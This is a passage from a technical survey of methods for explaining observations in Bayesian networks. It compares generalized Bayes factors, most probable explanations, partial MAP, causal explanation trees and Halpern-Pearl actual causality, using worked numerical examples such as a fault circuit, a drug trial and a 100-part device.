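The second form follows from Bayes' rule. It compares how probable the explanandum is when the explanation is true with how probable it is when the explanation is false.

If A is shorted, current is certain to flow. If A is sound, current flows only if B and at least one of C and D are shorted, which has probability 0.1 × 0.235 = 0.0235. The factor for A is therefore 1 / 0.0235 = 42.6. The same calculation gives these results for other statements.

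| Statement | Prior | Posterior | Current if true | Current if false | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is shorted | 0.016 | 0.409 | 1 | 0.0235 | 42.6 |
| B and C are shorted | 0.015 | 0.383 | 1 | 0.0245 | 40.8 |
| B and D are shorted | 0.010 | 0.256 | 1 | 0.0294 | 34.0 |
| B is shorted | 0.10 | 0.632 | 0.247 | 0.0160 | 15.5 |
| D is shorted | 0.10 | 0.292 | 0.114 | 0.0308 | 3.7 |
| D is sound | 0.90 | 0.708 | 0.0308 | 0.114 | 0.27 |

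"D is sound" has the highest posterior in the table and the lowest factor. A shorted D gives the current another path, so current is more probable if D is shorted than if it is sound. Observing current therefore lowers the odds that D is sound from 9:1 to about 2.4:1. The posterior is high only because D was already very likely to be sound. The method rejects the statement for the same reason that Chajewska and Halpern refused to call "heads-biased" an explanation of tails.

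The factor also discourages unnecessary detail. In terms of explanatory power, $EP$, the formula is

$$GBF(x,e)=1+\frac{EP(x,e)-1}{1-P(x\mid e)}.$$

Every set of faults sufficient to produce the current, such as A alone, B with C, or all four gates together, has the same explanatory power, 1 / 0.0391 = 25.6, so explanatory power can't be used to rank them. The generalized Bayes factor can be used instead because it also rises with the posterior. Adding "D is sound" to "B and C are shorted" leaves the explanatory power at 25.6 but lowers the posterior from 0.383 to 0.345, and the factor drops from 40.8 to 38.5. Yuan and colleagues prove that the factor always drops when an explanation raises the probability of the explanandum and an added detail doesn't change that probability further.

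They present the factor as a way to turn Chajewska and Halpern's pair of numbers, explanatory power and prior, into a complete ranking. It does so, but explanatory power is constant among explanations that guarantee the explanandum, so the factor ranks these by their posteriors, which gives the same order as their priors. Here A ranks above B and C because 0.016 is greater than 0.015. The new method ranks these candidates the same way as the old one, but it also allows incomplete explanations as candidates.

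The factor also reflects *explaining away*, in which one cause makes another unnecessary. Seeing the current raises the probability that A is shorted from 0.016 to 0.409. If the engineer then finds that B and C are both shorted, they explain the current without A, and the probability that A is shorted returns to 0.016. Given B and C, the factor for A is exactly 1, so there is no reason to add A to the explanation.

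### The circuit with unreliable connections

For their own test, Yuan and colleagues replace the ideal circuit with one whose connections sometimes fail, so even a shorted gate may not pass its current on. Most connections work at least 98% of the time, but the one between A and the circuit's output works only 90% of the time.

Now B and C come first, with a factor of 42.6, and A is second with 39.4. (A also had 42.6 in the ideal circuit, but this is a coincidence.) The probability of current is 0.97 if B and C are shorted and 0.90 if A is. This difference outweighs A's slightly higher prior, so B and C also have the higher posterior, 0.394 against 0.391. But the order depends on an assumption about one wire. If the connection from A worked 95% of the time instead, A would be first again, at 41.6 against 41.2. It is more sensible to treat both as good explanations than to insist on the order,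 because any factor from 30 to 100 is very strong support on the scale that Yuan and colleagues take from Jeffreys.

Other methods give a variety of answers on this version of the circuit.

| Method | First choice |
|---|---|
| Most relevant explanation | B and C are shorted |
| Partial MAP with the four gates as targets | B and C are shorted, A and D are sound |
| Most probable statement about one gate | D is sound |
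| Highest likelihood | All four gates are shorted |
| Shortening the most probable settings | B and D are shorted |
| Both kinds of explanation tree | A is shorted |

The partial MAP contains the most relevant explanation but adds two working gates, without indicating which parts matter. Ranking by likelihood gives the absurd result that everything is broken, because each additional short makes it slightly more certain that current flows. Shimony's independence rule can't remove any of the gates, since none of them is strictly irrelevant.

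De Campos, Gámez and Moral's method of shortening the most probable settings, applied to a list of three, finds the same three explanations as Yuan and colleagues: B with C, A alone, and B with D. But it ranks them by likelihood, which puts B with D first at 0.98, ahead of B with C at 0.97. The connections through D are slightly better, and in this ranking that outweighs D's lower probability of being shorted.

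An explanation tree adds one variable at a time and branches on its values. Flores, Gámez and Moral proposed a version that adds the variable most informative about the other targets. Nielsen and colleagues' version adds the one with the greatest causal influence on the explanandum. Both reasonably start with A, but then they branch on D or C and never reach the combinations of B with C or B with D. B has less effect than A on its own, so considering one variable at a time misses how much B matters in combination with others. The second-best answer from Nielsen and colleagues' tree is "A is sound and C is shorted", in which case current would flow only about one time in ten.

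Users may want more than one explanation, but the four explanations with the highest factors are all versions of "B and C are shorted", some of which add that A or D is sound. Yuan and colleagues therefore remove an explanation if a shorter part of it scores at least as high, or if a longer explanation that contains it scores higher. The top three are then B with C, A alone, and B with D. These are exactly the smallest sufficient sets from logic-based diagnosis, which is encouraging because the program used only probabilities to find them.

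The method also does well on a small medical network in which smoking can cause both lung cancer and bronchitis. For an abnormal X-ray, the partial MAP over three diseases is lung cancer and bronchitis but not tuberculosis. Bronchitis has no direct effect on the X-ray in this model, but the partial MAP includes it because it is common, especially among smokers. The most relevant explanation is lung cancer alone, with a factor of 16.4, compared with 1.25 for bronchitis. Derks and de Waal use the same network to explain shortness of breath, and find that smoking is a probable cause but not the most relevant one.

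Yuan and colleagues tried five small networks in all and judged the results by whether they seemed intuitive and concise. That is weak evidence that the factor measures the right thing, because they also designed the factor.

### Where the factor goes wrong

The generalized Bayes factor can favour a hypothesis that is necessary for the explanandum but not sufficient. Suppose a test shows that A is sound. Current must then come through B, so "B is shorted" has a posterior of 1 and an infinite factor, while "B and C are shorted" has a factor of 116. The most relevant explanation is therefore "B is shorted", even though B alone gives current with a probability of less than a quarter. Yuan and colleagues object to this answer in the original problem, arguing that B needs C or D to explain the current fully.

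The rule that produces the infinite score is deliberate. The argument for it is that going from any doubt to complete certainty is extremely significant, however small the doubt was. But the rule would also make oxygen an unbeatable explanation of a forest fire if someone had been very slightly unsure beforehand that oxygen was present. Oxygen gets this score because a fire is impossible without it, and the factor gives too little weight to how rarely oxygen leads to a fire.

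Rarity can also be given too little weight. The tails-biased coin has a factor of nine even if only one coin in a million is biased that way, so it is still the most relevant explanation of a single toss that lands tails. A doctor who used the factor to decide what to treat would often treat diseases that patients didn't have.

Explanations in this method can't contain "or", which matters in the original circuit. "B is shorted, and so is at least one of C and D" is an explanation an engineer might naturally give, and it has a posterior of 0.60 and a factor of 62.5, well above A's 42.6. Yuan and colleagues exclude such explanations because even a few causes can be joined by "or" in a huge number of ways, and it isn't clear which to choose. Their concern is reasonable, since joining all the sufficient sets gives "A is shorted, or B is shorted together with C or D", which only restates that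 current flows and so has an infinite factor. A modeller could instead add a target variable for whether current can pass through B's branch, but then the best explanation would again depend on which variables the modeller thought to include.

Finding the best explanation is also harder than computing one factor. With $n$ yes-or-no targets there are $3^n-1$ candidates, or about 14 million for 15 targets. According to *Exact Algorithms for MRE Inference* (Zhu and Yuan, 2016), checking every candidate is feasible only up to about that size. A program can't safely build the explanation one variable at a time, because it might miss pairs such as B and C. Zhu and Yuan's algorithms instead calculate an upper limit on the factor for a whole group of candidates and skip the group if that limit is below the best factor found so far. These algorithms were the first to solve some networks exactly.

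Yuan and colleagues wanted a method that works whether or not the variables have a causal interpretation, so the formula does not represent causes. If a warning lamp lights exactly when current flows, and someone includes the lamp among the targets, then "the lamp is lit" has an infinite factor as an explanation of the current.

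## Causes, effects and known facts, shown with a drug trial

In a drug trial that Nielsen and colleagues take from Pearl's book *Causality* (2000), the drug makes patients less likely to recover. The recovery rate is 70% without the drug and 60% with it for men, and 30% without it and 20% with it for women. Yet if the fact to be explained is that a patient recovered, the most probable explanation (MPE) is that the patient is a man who took the drug, with a posterior probability of 0.5.

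The published figures fit a trial in which half the patients were men, and 75% of the men and 25% of the women took the drug.

| Patient | Prior of the combination | Recovery rate | Joint probability with recovery | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, drug | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.2250 | 0.50 |
| Woman, no drug | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.1125 | 0.25 |
| Man, no drug | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0.0875 | 0.19 |
| Woman, drug | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.06 |
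| Total | 1 | | 0.45 | 1 |

The drug is in the explanation because most of the men took it. If a share $q$ of the men take the drug, "man, drug" ranks above "man, no drug" when $0.6q>0.7(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 54%. If only half the men had taken it, the MPE would have been "man, no drug".

A rule that limits explanations to causal ancestors of the observations doesn't remove the drug, because the drug affects recovery, though it makes recovery less likely. Gärdenfors's rule doesn't remove it either, because a man who took the drug recovers with probability 0.60, above the overall 0.45. Being a man raises the probability of recovery more than the drug lowers it.

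Nielsen and colleagues find something similar in a network about university marks. When a student fails a course, the MPE is that the student was bad at theory but good at practical work, even though good practical work makes failure less likely.

### Effects in the explanation

The drug influences recovery, but an MPE can also include things that have no influence on the explanandum. This happens in the Asia network, the small medical network discussed earlier. In that network, tuberculosis and lung cancer can each cause an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath. Bronchitis can also cause shortness of breath, and a visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely.

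For an abnormal X-ray, the MPE describes a smoker with lung cancer, bronchitis and shortness of breath who has not been to Asia, and its posterior probability is 0.24. Nielsen and colleagues print tuberculosis as present too, but this looks like a misprint, because tuberculosis is rare in this network and the cancer already accounts for the X-ray. Shortness of breath can't make an X-ray abnormal, but the MPE includes it because every variable must have a value, and a patient with both cancer and bronchitis is probably short of breath. Derks and de Waal show the reverse case, in which the MPE for shortness of breath includes an X-ray result.

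Adding explanatory power to the ranking doesn't help with this, because explanatory power is symmetrical:

$$EP(h,e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e)}=\frac{P(h\text{ and }e)}{P(h)\,P(e)}=EP(e,h).$$

The formula gives an explanation the same score when cause and effect are swapped. Rain raises the probability of wet grass by the same factor as wet grass raises the probability of rain. In Halpern and Pearl's example, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but it would be odd to explain the height by the shadow.

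### Known facts as explanations

Suppose we know that it rained and ask why the grass is wet. The obvious answer is the rain, but an MPE program can't give it. The program treats both the rain and the wet grass as observations to account for, and its answer adds information only about unobserved variables such as the sprinkler. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a program should distinguish the observation to be explained (the explanandum) from the others, and be able to use the others in its explanation.

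Chajewska and Halpern also separate the explanandum from the other observations, but they follow Gärdenfors and require an explanation to be something the person doesn't already know. On their definition, a fire doesn't explain smoke to someone who knows about the fire. Part of this disagreement comes from their assumption that the user knows everything the system knows, a simplification they call unrealistic. A program with a patient's full medical record could usefully tell a doctor which entry accounts for a symptom, even if the doctor has read every entry.

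### Explaining a fact and explaining a belief

If someone says that it rained last night and we ask why they think so, "the grass is wet" is a good answer, but it would be useless if we could see the rain and wanted to know what caused it.

Chajewska and Halpern attribute the difference to what is being explained, which is the rain in one question and the belief that it rained in the other. Wet grass doesn't cause rain, but believing that the grass is wet can cause someone to believe that it rained. So they can still hold that all explanations are causal. Similarly, if a doctor tells Bob that David has a disease, David's symptoms don't explain the disease, but they do explain why the doctor believes David has it.

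They sketch how to turn a network about the world into one about beliefs. Each variable represents the agent's belief about the original variable, and the arrows become links without a direction, since belief can pass from cause to effect or back. The method also links variables that have a common effect, because learning about one cause can change what someone believes about another. Finally, it adds variables for the observations that every belief should ultimately go back to, such as seeing the grass or hearing the doctor.

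Under this condition, we can't justify including shortness of breath in the MPE for the abnormal X-ray by calling it evidence for lung cancer. Nobody observed that the patient was short of breath. The program inferred it from the diseases, so it can't be a reason for believing the patient has them.

### Setting a variable instead of observing it

To explain the recovery, we need to know what the drug does, and the overall recovery rates are misleading about this. Half of all patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't, even though among both men and women, those who took it recovered less often. The overall rate was higher with the drug because three quarters of those who took it were men, who recovered more often than women. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

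An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the product formula for a Bayesian network, this means deleting that variable's own probability table and fixing its value everywhere else. Pearl writes this as "do". If we gave the drug to everybody, half of them would be men, so

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{drug}))=0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.2=0.40.$$

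If we gave the drug to nobody, the result would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. The 0.7 and 0.3 have swapped places from the previous calculation.

Using interventions also keeps effects out of explanations. Forcing someone to be short of breath wouldn't change the probability of an abnormal X-ray, and pushing down a barometer's needle wouldn't cause a storm.

### Causal explanation trees

Nielsen and colleagues build their *causal explanation tree* from interventions. The program starts by choosing the variable with the greatest influence on the explanandum, which it measures by *causal information flow*. When there are no other observations, the flow from a variable $X$ to an explanandum $e$ is

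$$I(X\to e)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)\,P(e\mid do(x))}{P(e)}\,\log_2\frac{P(e\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}P(x')\,P(e\mid do(x'))}.$$

The logarithm compares the probability of $e$ when $X$ has the value $x$ with its average over all values of $X$. A variable that has no effect on $e$ has a flow of zero. In the drug trial, the flow is 0.112 for sex and 0.009 for the drug, so sex goes at the top of the tree.

The program then draws a branch for each value, treats that value as set by intervention, and repeats the calculation for the remaining variables. It stops when no variable's flow reaches a chosen minimum. With a minimum of zero, as in the published test, both branches divide again according to whether the patient took the drug. Each of the four ends, or leaves, gets the score

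$$\log_2\frac{P(e\mid do(h))}{P(e)},$$

where $h$ is the set of values along the branch.

| Leaf | Recovery rate under intervention | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Man, no drug | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Man, drug | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Woman, no drug | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| Woman, drug | 0.20 | −1.17 |

For both sexes, the score is now lower with the drug than without it, as it should be. A negative score means the combination makes recovery less likely than average.

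However, the score doesn't measure how common a combination is. Only 19% of the patients who recovered were men without the drug, so using the top leaf to guess a recovered patient's sex and treatment would usually give the wrong answer. At a leaf that fixes both causes, setting them and observing them give the same probability, so the score is just the logarithm of explanatory power and leaves out priors for the same reason explanatory power does.

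The method does better when the facts about the patient are already known. To test whether an observed fact helps to explain $e$, the program temporarily removes it from the observations and calculates how much setting it to its actual value would change the probability of $e$. Take a man who took the drug and recovered. With the drug known but his sex removed, recovery has an average probability of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50, and setting his sex to male raises it to 0.60, for a score of 0.26. With his sex known but the drug removed, the average is 0.625, and setting the drug to taken lowers it to 0.60, for a score of −0.06. So being a man helps to explain his recovery, and he recovered despite the drug. An MPE program couldn't address this question, because it would have nothing left to infer.

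In the Asia network, the causal explanation tree can likewise use smoking to explain a known smoker's shortness of breath. The earlier, non-causal explanation tree can't, and its best explanation is a normal X-ray.

Nielsen and colleagues also report scores for a method they call Bayes' factor, which they credit to Yuan and Lu: 2.27 for "man", 1.68 for "man, no drug" and 1.25 for "drug". The formula they print gives only the posterior odds, which would be 0.24 for "man, no drug". Apart from a small rounding difference, their scores match the generalized Bayes factor, which divides the posterior odds by the prior odds. The two formulas agree for "man" and "drug" because each has a prior of one half. The 1.25 for "drug" reflects a flaw in the method, because it is the ratio of the observed recovery rates, 0.50 and 0.40. With interventions, the same ratio would be 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

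### Did the drug cause this recovery?

Causal explanation trees use average effects, which don't determine what happened in a single case. The drug may have cured this man even if it hurt more men than it helped. Halpern and Pearl base their definition of explanation on *actual causes*, which are the events that brought about a particular outcome.

Their models consist of equations that determine each variable exactly from the variables that influence it and some background conditions. All the uncertainty is about the background conditions. A full setting of these conditions is called a *context*, and it determines all the other variables.

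The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would not have happened without it. This test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) reviews the current definition, which lets us hold some variables at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. The same argument fails for Billy, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle. The definition also requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous.

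The drug network doesn't contain enough information to apply this test. In its tables, 60% of men recover with the drug and 70% without it. Those rates fit a drug that never cures a man and prevents recovery in 10% of men. They fit equally well a drug that cures 30% of men and prevents recovery in 40%. In the first case, the drug caused none of the recoveries among men who took it, and in the second it caused half. Choosing between the two requires equations, which contain more information than the probabilities.

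### Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation

An explanation, for Halpern and Pearl, is something the person doesn't know for certain but which, if true, would be an actual cause of the explanandum whatever else turned out to be the case. They represent a person's knowledge by the set of contexts that the person considers possible. The definition has four conditions:

- The explanandum is true in all of these contexts.
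- The explanation is a cause of the explanandum in every one of these contexts where the explanation is true. (It may consist of several facts together.)
- No smaller part of the explanation meets the second condition.
- The explanation is true in some of these contexts and false in others.

In one example, a forest has burned down, and the possible causes include two arsonists and lightning. If a single match is enough to start the fire, "the first arsonist dropped a match" is an explanation. If it takes two matches, that is not an explanation, because the first arsonist could have been the only one to drop a match while lightning burned the forest. The explanation when two matches are needed is "both arsonists dropped matches".

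Requiring the explanation to be a cause in every such context is strict. Halpern and Pearl use a suntan example from Gärdenfors. Victoria is tanned. She may have been to the Canary Islands, it may have been sunny there, and she may have used a tanning salon. "She was in the Canaries and it was sunny" is a full explanation. They call "She was in the Canaries" a *partial explanation*, because she could have gone there in bad weather and got her tan at the salon. Its *goodness* is the probability, given the tan and the trip, that the trip was a cause.

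They also change the measure of explanatory power. Gärdenfors used the probability that the explanandum occurs given the explanation, whereas they use the probability that it occurs and the explanation is a cause of it. The numbers in this table are invented and based on independent probabilities of 0.1 that Victoria goes to the Canaries, 0.8 that it is sunny there, and 0.2 that she uses a salon.

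| Explanation of the tan | Goodness | Explanatory power (new measure) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Canaries and sun | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Salon | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

The trip would score 0.84 on Gärdenfors's measure, which would also count tans that came from the salon. The difference between the two measures is small here, but much larger for a barometer. Rain is very probable when a barometer falls, so the falling barometer scores highly on Gärdenfors's measure, but it scores zero on the new one because it never causes rain. A user still has to weigh the three columns to decide whether "Canaries" is better than "Canaries and sun".

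Harding and colleagues think this trade-off partly disappears if we consider what the listener can work out. They agree that the explanandum should be known, but reject the other three conditions. In their version of the case, Alice explains her tan to Bob by saying "because I was in Rome", which tells him that Rome was an actual cause. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon would leave Alice tanned, but Rome is a cause in only two, both sunny. Bob can therefore infer that it was sunny even though Alice doesn't mention it. This is a good reason to accept short explanations from a speaker who knows what happened, but it doesn't apply to a program that is unsure whether the trip caused the tan.

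The choice of variables also affects what counts as an explanation under this definition, as it does for the MPE, though in a different way. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The picture tube may be faulty, but sometimes the picture disappears for unknown reasons while the tube is fine. If these unknown reasons are only part of the background, the missing picture may have no full explanation. If the modeller adds a variable for them, that variable becomes an explanation, even though nobody has learned anything. Halpern and Pearl compare this to naming a cluster of symptoms so that the name can serve as a diagnosis.

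### The revised definition

Halpern later revised the definition. Chockler and Halpern point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that the revised definition, unlike the older one, requires an explanation to be enough to produce the explanandum in every context that the person considers possible. The revised definition also requires that, wherever the explanation and the explanandum are both true, some part of the explanation be part of an actual cause.

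Halpern and Pass illustrate this with someone who knows that the bottle broke and that Suzy threw a rock, but doesn't know whether Billy threw one too or, if he did, whose rock hit first. Suzy's throw alone would always have been enough to break the bottle. But if Billy's rock hit first, her throw wasn't a cause, so the explanation is that both of them threw.

The revision also makes the condition about prior knowledge optional. An explanation that the person already knows counts as "trivial", whereas the older definition didn't count it as an explanation at all. This change brings the definition closer to Nielsen and colleagues' view that rain can explain wet grass even when someone already knows it rained.

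The definition of cause still has a weakness. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a ticking bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. Bob runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the definition, his running away counts as a cause, because the bomb wouldn't have exploded if he had stayed and entered the right code. That is reasonable if Bob knew the code, but not if he would have had to guess it. One remedy is to consider only reasonably normal alternatives, and Halpern and Pass are still working out how to build this into their more general version.

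### What the definition costs and where people use it

Checking an explanation means searching through alternatives and through sets of variables to hold fixed, in every context that the person considers possible. For the original definition, Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2003) proved in *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* that checking a proposed explanation is, in the general case, roughly at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks classes of problems by difficulty. They also proved that deciding whether any explanation exists over given variables is at the third level. The first level includes problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as many scheduling puzzles. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that each level is harder than the one below.

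In practice, people use approximations. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. In its main example, a bank rejects every woman outright and checks the credit of men only. A woman with bad credit applies and is rejected. Changing only her sex wouldn't have helped, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her. Changing only her credit wouldn't have helped either. But she never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed and change her sex, she would have got the loan. Her sex is therefore the actual cause. SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among a model's inputs, tends to attribute the rejection about equally to sex and credit.

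Their program samples which variables to change and which to hold fixed, then averages the results into a score. It agreed with exact actual causality on all ten checks in a synthetic model, and it kept working on problems too large for the exact method. They also ran it on a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points. However, sampling can miss a cause that shows up only when the program holds one unusual set of variables fixed. The analyst also has to choose how much weight to give each possibility, though giving little weight to freak circumstances would help with cases like Bob's code.

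Image classifiers are another application. Chockler and Halpern treat the pixels as causes and the label as the outcome, and expect approximations to come very close to the exact explanations except on very convoluted inputs. But a set of pixels may be enough to produce a label even when the classifier's confidence in that label is very low. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a sufficient set of pixels has a confidence of only 0.04, while a larger "complete" explanation has 0.757. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies the theory to failures of software-controlled machines, such as a car that uses a laser scanner to detect its track.

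### Must every explanation be causal?

Yuan and colleagues, whose generalized Bayes factor ignores the direction of causation, give several reasons for not requiring explanations to be causal. Decision-support programs explain concepts and chains of reasoning as well as events. Some explanations in physics use the geometry of spacetime instead of forces. People also disagree about what causation is and how deep a causal explanation must go. Some are satisfied with "the rock broke the window", while others want the mechanics. An effect can also explain a belief in its cause, as when wet grass explains why someone believes that it rained.

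The last example isn't a convincing objection to Chajewska and Halpern, who would say that one belief caused the other. The geometrical explanations are better counterexamples to the claim that all explanations are causal, but they have little to do with diagnosis.

Yuan and colleagues' strongest argument is that in many fields, people know which things go together but not which cause which, so a rule that allowed only causes as explanations would leave them with none. Causal explanation trees require knowing the direction of every arrow and assume that no unobserved variable influences two variables in the model. Even Nielsen and colleagues note that programs that learn networks from data often can't determine all the directions.

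Suppose the two-valued variable in the drug trial were blood pressure instead of sex, that the drug changed it, and that every number stayed the same. The drug now has no causes in the model, so giving it to everyone produces the recovery rate observed among those who took it, 0.50, and withholding it produces 0.40. The drug helps because it moves patients into the group that recovers more often. In the original model, where the variable is sex, the drug harms patients even though all the probabilities are identical. The posterior, explanatory power and the generalized Bayes factor depend only on those probabilities, so they give the same answer in both models and are wrong about the drug in one of them.

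## Cost, low probability and fragile answers in a device with a hundred parts

Suppose a device has 100 parts and, after every available test, each part still has a 5% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Each part is more likely to be sound than faulty, so the MPE is that no part is faulty. The posterior probability of that explanation is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%, and on average five parts are faulty.

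| Number of faults | Number of worlds | Posterior of each world | Total posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0059 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.00031 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.000016 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 75 million | 0.0000000024 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | about $10^{-15}$ | 0.017 |

Each fault replaces a factor of 0.95 with 0.05, which makes a world 19 times less probable. A world with five particular faults is therefore about 2.5 million times less probable than the MPE, which has none. But there are 75 million worlds with exactly five faults, and together they are 30 times as probable as the MPE. The MPE is the most probable single world but a very untypical one, because it is chosen by comparing worlds one at a time, without counting how many are similar.

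Mr. Smith's hiking trails caused trouble because they were idle details, but no part of this device is one, and the MPE gives the best verdict on each part taken alone. Guessing "sound" for every part gets about 95 of them right on average, and no other guess does better. The trouble comes from asserting all 100 verdicts together. Pearl's rule is to accept whatever the MPE entails, so it accepts "no part is faulty", which is false with probability 99.4%. The rule avoids the contradiction in the lottery paradox, but here it does so by accepting a claim that is almost certainly false.

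Learning that the device has stopped working, which happens whenever at least one part is faulty, barely helps. It rules out the world with no faults, but the 100 worlds with a single fault then tie for most probable, at 0.03% each. The expected number of faults is still about five.

### Reporting more than one explanation

Peng and Reggia (1989), in *A comfort measure for diagnostic problem solving*, objected to programs that only compare the probabilities of diagnoses. Such a program can show that one diagnosis is 19 times as probable as the next, but not whether its probability is 60% or 0.6%. They proposed that the user choose a probability, the "comfort measure", and that the program report the smallest set of explanations whose posteriors add up to more than that.

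This works well for the four-gate circuit. The three best settings (B with C, A alone, and B with D) cover 83% of the probability, and five settings cover 92%. For the device, however, covering half of the probability takes about 31 million worlds, and covering 90% takes almost 100 billion. Such a list is too long to use, though its length does show that no short list of worlds is enough.

A list of the $k$ most probable explanations gives no such warning unless the program also prints their total probability. The 101 most probable worlds for the device are the one without faults and the 100 with a single fault, and together they have a probability of 3.7%. It would be much better to report that between two and eight parts are faulty, which has a probability of 90%, but a program can only report this if someone has given it a variable for the number of faults.

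Lists of this kind are still useful. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, mentions a doctor who wants to prescribe a drug that treats several plausible combinations of diseases, not just the most probable one. Comparing the best explanation with the second-best also shows how much more probable the best one is.

A program needs absolute posteriors to calculate what share of the probability a list covers, and an exact posterior requires a sum over every world that fits the observations. Peng and Reggia's program avoids the full sum by calculating upper and lower bounds on each posterior and tightening them as it generates more hypotheses. It usually reaches the comfort measure after generating only a small fraction of the possible hypotheses.

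Henrion (2013), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, takes a similar approach to a network for internal medicine with 576 diseases and over 4,000 findings. The search starts from "no disease" and adds one disease at a time. Each addition multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by some factor. In networks of this type, a disease's factor can't rise when the hypothesis gains other diseases, because those may already account for the same findings. If the factor is 1 or less, the program can ignore that disease in every hypothesis that extends the current one. Related reasoning puts an upper bound on the total probability of the combinations that the program hasn't examined.

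The method relies on a tiny fraction of the $2^{576}$ combinations having most of the probability. Henrion argues that combinations of more than five or six diseases are negligible, which is plausible when diseases are rare. In the device, each combination of seven or more faults also has a negligible probability, but all such combinations together have a probability of 23%.

### Finding the best world without listing them all

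A chain of three variables is enough to show how a program finds the MPE. In this invented example, a clogged filter can make a pump run hot, and a hot pump is more likely to be noisy. The filter is clogged with probability 0.4. The pump runs hot with probability 0.9 if the filter is clogged and 0.5 if it is clear. The pump is noisy with probability 0.8 if it is hot and 0.6 if it is cool. The noise is the observation to be explained.

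| Filter and pump | Prior of the combination | Joint probability with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clogged, hot | 0.36 | 0.288 |
| Clogged, cool | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| Clear, hot | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| Clear, cool | 0.30 | 0.180 |

The MPE is a clogged filter and a hot pump. *Variable elimination* finds it by removing one variable at a time. To remove the filter, the program works out the better filter state for each state of the pump. If the pump is hot, that is "clogged", at 0.36 against 0.30. If the pump is cool, it is "clear", at 0.30 against 0.04. The program keeps the two winning numbers and a note of which filter state each came from. It then multiplies them by the probabilities of noise, which gives 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288 for a hot pump and 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.180 for a cool one. The hot pump wins, and the note attached to it adds the clogged filter. In symbols, with $f$ for the filter, $p$ for the pump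 and $n$ for the noise,

$$\max_{f,p}P(f)\,P(p\mid f)\,P(n\mid p)=\max_p\Bigl[P(n\mid p)\,\max_f P(f)\,P(p\mid f)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum can skip the last factor because the noise depends on the filter only through the pump. This saves almost no work in a three-variable chain. But a chain of 100 two-valued variables has about $10^{30}$ worlds, and elimination finds the most probable one with only a few hundred multiplications.

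Pearl's 1987 algorithm does the same work by passing messages between neighbouring variables. It is nearly identical to the algorithm for computing ordinary probabilities, but takes maximums instead of sums. The notes matter when two explanations tie. Without them, a program might take one variable's value from the first explanation and another's from the second, producing a combination that is less probable than either or even impossible.

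Replacing sums with maximums also keeps unobserved effects in the calculation. When a program computes an ordinary probability, the probabilities of an unobserved effect's possible values add up to 1, so the effect drops out. In Pearl's example, accidents and lung cancer can both lead to death, so if death is in the model, a program looking for the MPE of a car accident will also work through the possibility of lung cancer. People don't reason like this, and in a large model it wastes a lot of computation. This was one of Pearl's reasons for choosing in advance which variables an explanation may include.

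Once a program has found the MPE, it can find the next few explanations with little extra computation. *An efficient approach for finding the MPE in belief networks* (Li and D'Ambrosio, 2013) describes a method that saves all the intermediate tables. The second-best world must differ from the best at one of the points where the program took a maximum, so the program only has to try the runner-up at each of those points. Each further explanation then takes time proportional to the number of variables. But the saved tables can be enormous, and the method doesn't help with the device, because a useful list would have billions of entries.

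### Why the partial MAP is harder

If the filter is the only target in the pump example, the program must sum over the states of the pump before it compares the states of the filter. The totals are 0.288 + 0.024 = 0.312 for "clogged" and 0.240 + 0.180 = 0.420 for "clear", so the partial MAP is a clear filter, although the MPE includes a clogged one.

If the program removed the filter first, as it did for the MPE, and then added up over the pump, it would get 0.288 + 0.180 = 0.468. That number isn't the probability of anything, because it combines a clogged filter in one case with a clear filter in the other. For the partial MAP, the program has to do the sums before the maximums. This leaves it much less choice of order than it has for the MPE, where it can remove the variables in whatever order keeps the tables small.

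A partial MAP can be much harder to compute than the MPE. Take a chain of 30 hidden two-valued variables, each with its own target attached. A program can find the MPE by working from one end of the chain, using tables that cover at most two variables. For the partial MAP, it has to sum out all the hidden variables first, and each sum links one more target to the earlier ones. The last table covers all 30 targets and has about a billion entries.

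Complexity theory makes the difference precise by classifying yes-or-no questions. Kwisthout collects the results for many versions of the problem, including these. "Complete" means a question is among the hardest in its class.

| Question | Class | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|
| Does some world that fits the observations have a prior above $q$? | NP-complete | There may be exponentially many candidates, but each is quick to check |
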